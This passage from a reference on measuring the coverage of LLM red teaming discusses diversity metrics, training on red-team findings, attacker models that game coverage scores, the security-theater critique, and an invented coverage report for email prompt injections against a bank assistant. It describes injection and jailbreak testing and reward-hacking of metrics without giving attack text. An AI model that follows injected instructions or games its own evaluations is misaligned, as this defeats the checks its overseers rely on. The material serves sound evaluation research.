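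Word-overlap scores are almost certain to fail, because rewording an attack improves the score. Embedding distances should do better, but they can vary with features unrelated to technique, such as length. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) trained an attacker three times and measured the average embedding distance between its attacks on the same behavior.

| | Distance before training | Distance after | Change in attack length |
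|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.221 | 0.143 | +89% |
| Run 2 | 0.228 | 0.137 | +16% |
| Run 3 | 0.235 | 0.143 | +107% |

An embedding model might place longer attacks closer together because they share more padding, so the fall in distance could have come from length. This is less likely because attacks in the second run grew far less than those in the other two runs, but the distance between them fell about as much. All three runs targeted the same set of behaviors, so they are weak evidence about other behaviors.

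Technique labels have a similar problem, because the same text can get different labels in different runs. In AutoPI's labeling, the average overlap between two runs was 0.96 for the six broad classes and 0.84 for the 132 sub-techniques, so the sub-technique score is noisier.

A serious objection to this whole test is that copies that look alike to people may be very different to a neural network. Kim and colleagues raise it in reply to NLC's inventors, who had assumed that 10,000 varied photographs must score higher than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs. The objection also applies to language models, which sometimes refuse a request in one wording and comply in another. The team should therefore keep only paraphrases that get the same result, because if a new wording exposes a failure that the old one missed, a higher score may be correct.

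### Training on sets of equal size

For developers who train on red-team findings, the most relevant test of a coverage metric is whether a higher-scoring set of findings produces a more robust model. Developers can compare two training sets that differ, as far as possible, only in coverage. Both should contain the same number of attacks, with similar success rates, and the same harmless examples. Developers then train several copies of the same model on each set to average out chance differences between runs. They should retest the models with an attacker that supplied neither set and can adapt to the retrained models, and also check whether the models refuse harmless requests too often.

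Lee and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence that varied attacks help in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*. They trained an attacker as a GFlowNet, which keeps writing weaker attacks alongside the strongest one, and added a second training phase to smooth the result. They report that attackers trained by reinforcement learning suffered mode collapse or failed to find effective attacks, even when rewarded for novelty. Models trained on the GFlowNet's attacks resisted attacks from attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

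Testing with other attackers was the right approach. But attacks from two methods can differ in strength and style as well as variety, so comparing the methods can't show how much of the benefit comes from variety. GFlowNets don't guarantee variety either. Kwon and colleagues call them notorious for unstable training and mode collapse.

A jailbreak study by Dabas and colleagues comes closer to the ideal design. According to AutoPI, it found that robustness to unseen attacks improved as the training data covered more attack skills, with the amount of data held fixed. AutoPI also reports a case from Anthropic in which training early versions of a model to recognize injections in the results of software tools left them more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted. A coverage score that counted only techniques, and not the places where injected text appeared, would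 have missed that gap.

These results make it plausible that broader data helps, but they don't validate any particular coverage score. Dabas and colleagues measured coverage with their own list of skills. The AutoPI paper does not train a model on its attacks, and it leaves a comparison with equal training budgets and adaptive retests to future work.

Research on image networks gives a reason not to assume that tests chosen for coverage are more useful. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared retraining on tests chosen for neuron coverage with ordinary adversarial training. It also compared a coverage-driven way of generating tests with gradient-based attacks, which use the network's own calculations to find damaging changes. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural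 Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), describes the coverage-driven method as less effective than the gradient-based attacks.

### Rewarding an attacker for the score

A metric can pass all of these tests and then stop working once an attacker is rewarded for raising it. Through training, the attacker learns the easiest way to raise the score, which may have little to do with finding new failures.

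In Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiment, attacks with no reward for neuron coverage succeeded 65% of the time on average. The success rate fell steadily as the weight on coverage increased, reaching 35% at the highest setting. Some of this drop is expected, because an attack optimized for two goals usually does worse on each. But if coverage were a good guide to failures, optimizing for it should have lowered the success rate much less.

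In earlier work, attackers of language models raised embedding diversity with simple tricks such as changing capitalization. Technique labels resist these tricks, because capitalization doesn't change the technique. But an attacker can still raise a simple count of techniques by padding every attack with techniques that don't help it succeed. Testers can check for this by removing one technique at a time and seeing whether the attack still works. An attacker can also gain coverage from the judge's mistakes, by finding a different attack for each cell that the judge wrongly counts as a success.

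Rewards for variety are worth keeping because attackers trained only for success tend to settle on a narrow range of attacks, and a modest reward can work. *MJ* (2026) added a diversity bonus to an attacker that writes jailbreaks over several turns. Its attacks became more varied, although the bonus may slightly reduce the success rate, according to the paper.

It is safest to train the attacker on one measure and report another that it has never been rewarded for. If the first rises and the second doesn't, the attacker has probably learned to exploit the score. People should also read a sample of the highest-scoring attacks. Developers may exploit the score too, because a team whose release depends on 90% coverage has a motive to merge the cells it can't fill.

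### Security theater and bounded claims

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) make the broader objection that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater". Security theater means precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

One review covered 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, two versions of Claude, and Bing Chat. The exercises had no shared definition of red teaming and no standard for reporting. Only three of the six published examples of the harmful behavior they found, and none reported its full cost. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model, and it was often hard to tell whether the fixes had worked. Testers with little time tended to return to whatever was easiest to break. A coverage percentage could make these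 problems worse by making a vague exercise look like a measurement.

Feffer and colleagues object to what people conclude from red teaming, not to the practice itself. In every case they studied, it revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Because the space of possible failures is unbounded, the best coverage claims are limited ones, which can still be true and useful. Chouldechova and colleagues describe what a claim has to specify: what counts as a successful attack, which goals the attacks target and how often, and the conditions, such as the attacker's access and resources. No finite set of tests can establish that a model is safe from prompt injection, but tests can establish that a particular attacker, with 40 attempts per cell, succeeded in 12 of 140 cells, and another team can check that result.

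This reply only partly answers the objection, because a developer can choose precise limits that make the model look good. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining bad behavior as any response containing the word "hibiscus", which is precise but has nothing to do with safety. So a bounded claim also needs a reason for its limits. It helps if the developer sets them before testing, lets outsiders criticize them, and lists the important risks it knowingly left out, as Feffer and colleagues recommend.

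### A specimen coverage report

The example below is this reference's own, and its figures are invented. It describes a bank's email assistant that developers have retrained on earlier red-team findings. Some entries answer questions that Feffer and colleagues suggest asking about any red-teaming exercise.

| What to disclose | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Assistant version 3.2, with its usual tools. Separate injection classifiers were switched off. |
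| Test space | Injections hidden in incoming email: 30 techniques × 5 attack goals = 150 cells. The bank's security team fixed the list before testing. |
| Left out | Images, attachments, languages other than English, and combinations of techniques. |
| Attacker | One language model that sees the assistant's replies but not its weights. Its training rewarded success, not coverage. |
| Effort | 40 attempts in each of 140 cells, or 5,600 in all. Ten cells were untested because a tool was unavailable. |
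| Labels | A separate model checked that each attempt used the assigned technique. The attacker rewrote those that didn't. |
| Judge | Flagged 84 responses, of which people confirmed 56. People also read 300 responses that the judge had passed and found no failures. |
| Coverage of the test space | 140 of 150 cells tried (93%). |
| Results | 56 of 5,600 attempts succeeded (1.0%), in 12 cells and with 7 techniques. If the judge missed as many failures as the sample of 300 allows, the rate could be about 2%. |
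| Cells without a failure | 128. Even if the attempts were independent, the failure rate in any one of these cells could be as high as 7%. |
| Unseen kinds of failure | No estimate, because the attacker worked through the cells in order and the repeat counts are not a random sample. |
| Independent attack | Three outside testers worked separately for 20 hours each. One succeeded, with a technique that is not on the list. |
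| Ordinary work | Completed 96% of 400 harmless tasks, compared with 97% before retraining. |
| Checks on the metric | Planted flaws: tau of 0.4 between coverage and flaws found, across 60 test sets of equal size. Rewording: coverage changed by one point. Later failures: review due in six months. Training benefit: not tested. |
| Claim | Against this attacker, email injections of the listed kinds succeed in about 1% to 2% of attempts. The outside tester's success shows that the list is incomplete. |
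| Valid until | The model, its tools or the attacker changes. |
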